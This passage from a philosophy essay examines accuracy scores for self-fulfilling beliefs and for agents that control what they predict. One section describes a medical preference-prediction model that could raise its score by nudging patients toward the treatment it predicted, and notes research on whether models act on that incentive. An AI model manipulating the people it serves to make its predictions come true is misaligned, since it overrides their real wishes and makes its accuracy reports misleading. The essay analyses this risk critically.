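This approach also gives a sensible answer for the coin whose chance of landing heads depended on the forecast. It favours the honest forecast over the false one that scored better, because only the honest one matched the coin's actual chance of landing heads.

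An agent can't choose between self-fulfilling beliefs by asking only whether each would fit the chances. In another of Greaves's cases, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and any level of confidence would fit because his chance of success equals his confidence *x*. His expected inaccuracy is *x*(1 − *x*), which is 0.25 if he gives himself an even chance, 0.09 if he is 90% confident, and 0 if he is certain of success or certain of failure. If Bob chooses a belief for the accuracy it will bring, he should therefore be certain of one or the other, and it doesn't matter which.

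Some philosophers prefer to judge beliefs by how well they fit the evidence. This standard gives the right answer about Emily, who has conclusive evidence that there is a child. It doesn't help Bob, who needs some other reason to choose a belief, such as wanting to reach the other side.

Konek and Levinstein's solution requires Emily to judge her beliefs by the chances she knows about, even where her own confidence differs from them. They admit that this rule gives the wrong answer when a person can gain accuracy by misjudging the chances.

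Under their distinction, the woman who closed her window is not at fault. She believes the room will stay close to 20 °C, and it does. Closing the window worked in practice, and it made the temperature easier to predict. But a fuller score would also cover her predictions of the temperature with the window open, where her squared error still averages 25. Whether she seems to know more than before depends on which questions the score includes.

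### A model that persuades its patients

In *Predicting and Preferring*, Sharadin points out that an accuracy score doesn't distinguish correcting a model from changing the world to match it. If a climate model predicted too much warming, people could make it accurate by emitting enough carbon. This could become a practical problem in medical forecasting.

Sharadin discusses a proposal to use machine learning to predict which treatments incapacitated patients would want. Most patients have left no written instructions, and the people who decide for them are often wrong about their wishes. To show what could go wrong, Sharadin imagines a doctor whose model predicts that a patient wants radiation. The patient, who is awake, says he would prefer surgery. The doctor then offers him gruesome pictures of surgical accidents, because his answer lowers the model's accuracy score.

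A model could have a similar effect without such a doctor. People tend to grow fonder of things they see often, and a recommender shows them more of whatever it predicts they will like. Suppose 40 out of 100 patients would choose radiation. A model that predicts radiation for all 100 is right 40 times. If seeing the predictions leads 30 more patients to choose radiation, it is right 70 times, even though the model hasn't improved. The doctors wanted to know what patients would choose without the model's influence, and the higher score doesn't measure that.

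Sharadin argues that before researchers try a model on patients, they should have to show that it has no incentive to shape preferences, but knows of no method for showing this. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest that whether a model would act on such an incentive depends on how it was trained. Incapacitated patients can't react to a prediction, so the model would have to influence them earlier, perhaps while they were healthy and recording their wishes.

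### Taking away the controls

One way to test what an agent knows about a world it controls is to take away its control and ask it to predict what will happen next. The agent has to answer before it receives any new inputs, or it could learn during the test. Its predictions should also be compared with a baseline, such as forecasts based only on long-run averages.

Suppose the furnace fails in a house with a thermostat set to 20 °C, and the house cools to 8 °C overnight. If the setting is treated as a prediction, it is wrong by 12 degrees, and the thermostat contains no other prediction. A controller with an internal 24-hour cycle would do better, because the cycle continues after the furnace stops and an engineer could still use it to forecast when the house will be warmest and coldest.

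Suppose a gardener breaks her leg in July. Until then she has predicted her garden well, partly because she watered whatever was dry and pulled up whatever she didn't want. Now she has to predict which of ten plants will still be alive in six weeks if nobody touches them. If she gives 90% to the correct outcome for each plant, her total on the scale used for Emily is 0.1. Her neighbour's garden looked just as good, but he only followed the instructions on the labels. He can do no better than give each plant an even chance, so his total is 2.5. While both were still gardening, their predictions would have looked equally good.

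An agent that writes its own inputs does badly on this test. Once it loses that power, its next input comes from a world it hasn't observed since it began writing its inputs. If it remembers anything from before then, its score depends mainly on how much it had learned by that point.

A good prediction score doesn't show that the agent learned anything from being in control. A gardener who predicts her garden well, for example, may have learned everything she knows from a book before planting anything.

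Removing control also tests only one change, from the usual action to none. That is enough to expose the false model of the heated room. But the gardener might know exactly what neglect would do to her plants and not what doubling the fertiliser would do. A more thorough tester would ask Woodward's questions about many different actions, including ones the agent has never tried.

The test may be unfair to practical skill. A good cyclist might not know what a moving bicycle does without a rider. People who think we know things by making and doing them could say she understands bicycles anyway, and a test that scores only predictions can't show they are wrong.

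Taking away control sometimes removes the thing to be predicted. Huygens's clocks don't fall into step if somebody holds the beam still, as Bruineberg and colleagues note. If the clocks are already in step and their natural rates differ by a second a day, they will be half a second apart after twelve hours, and neither can allow for the difference. Removing control seems a fair test of the clocks, but it would be a less fair test of a person. Suppose a woman knows that she will go running tomorrow because she has decided to. If somebody else decides for her, her failure to predict what she will do doesn't show that she misunderstood her own decision.
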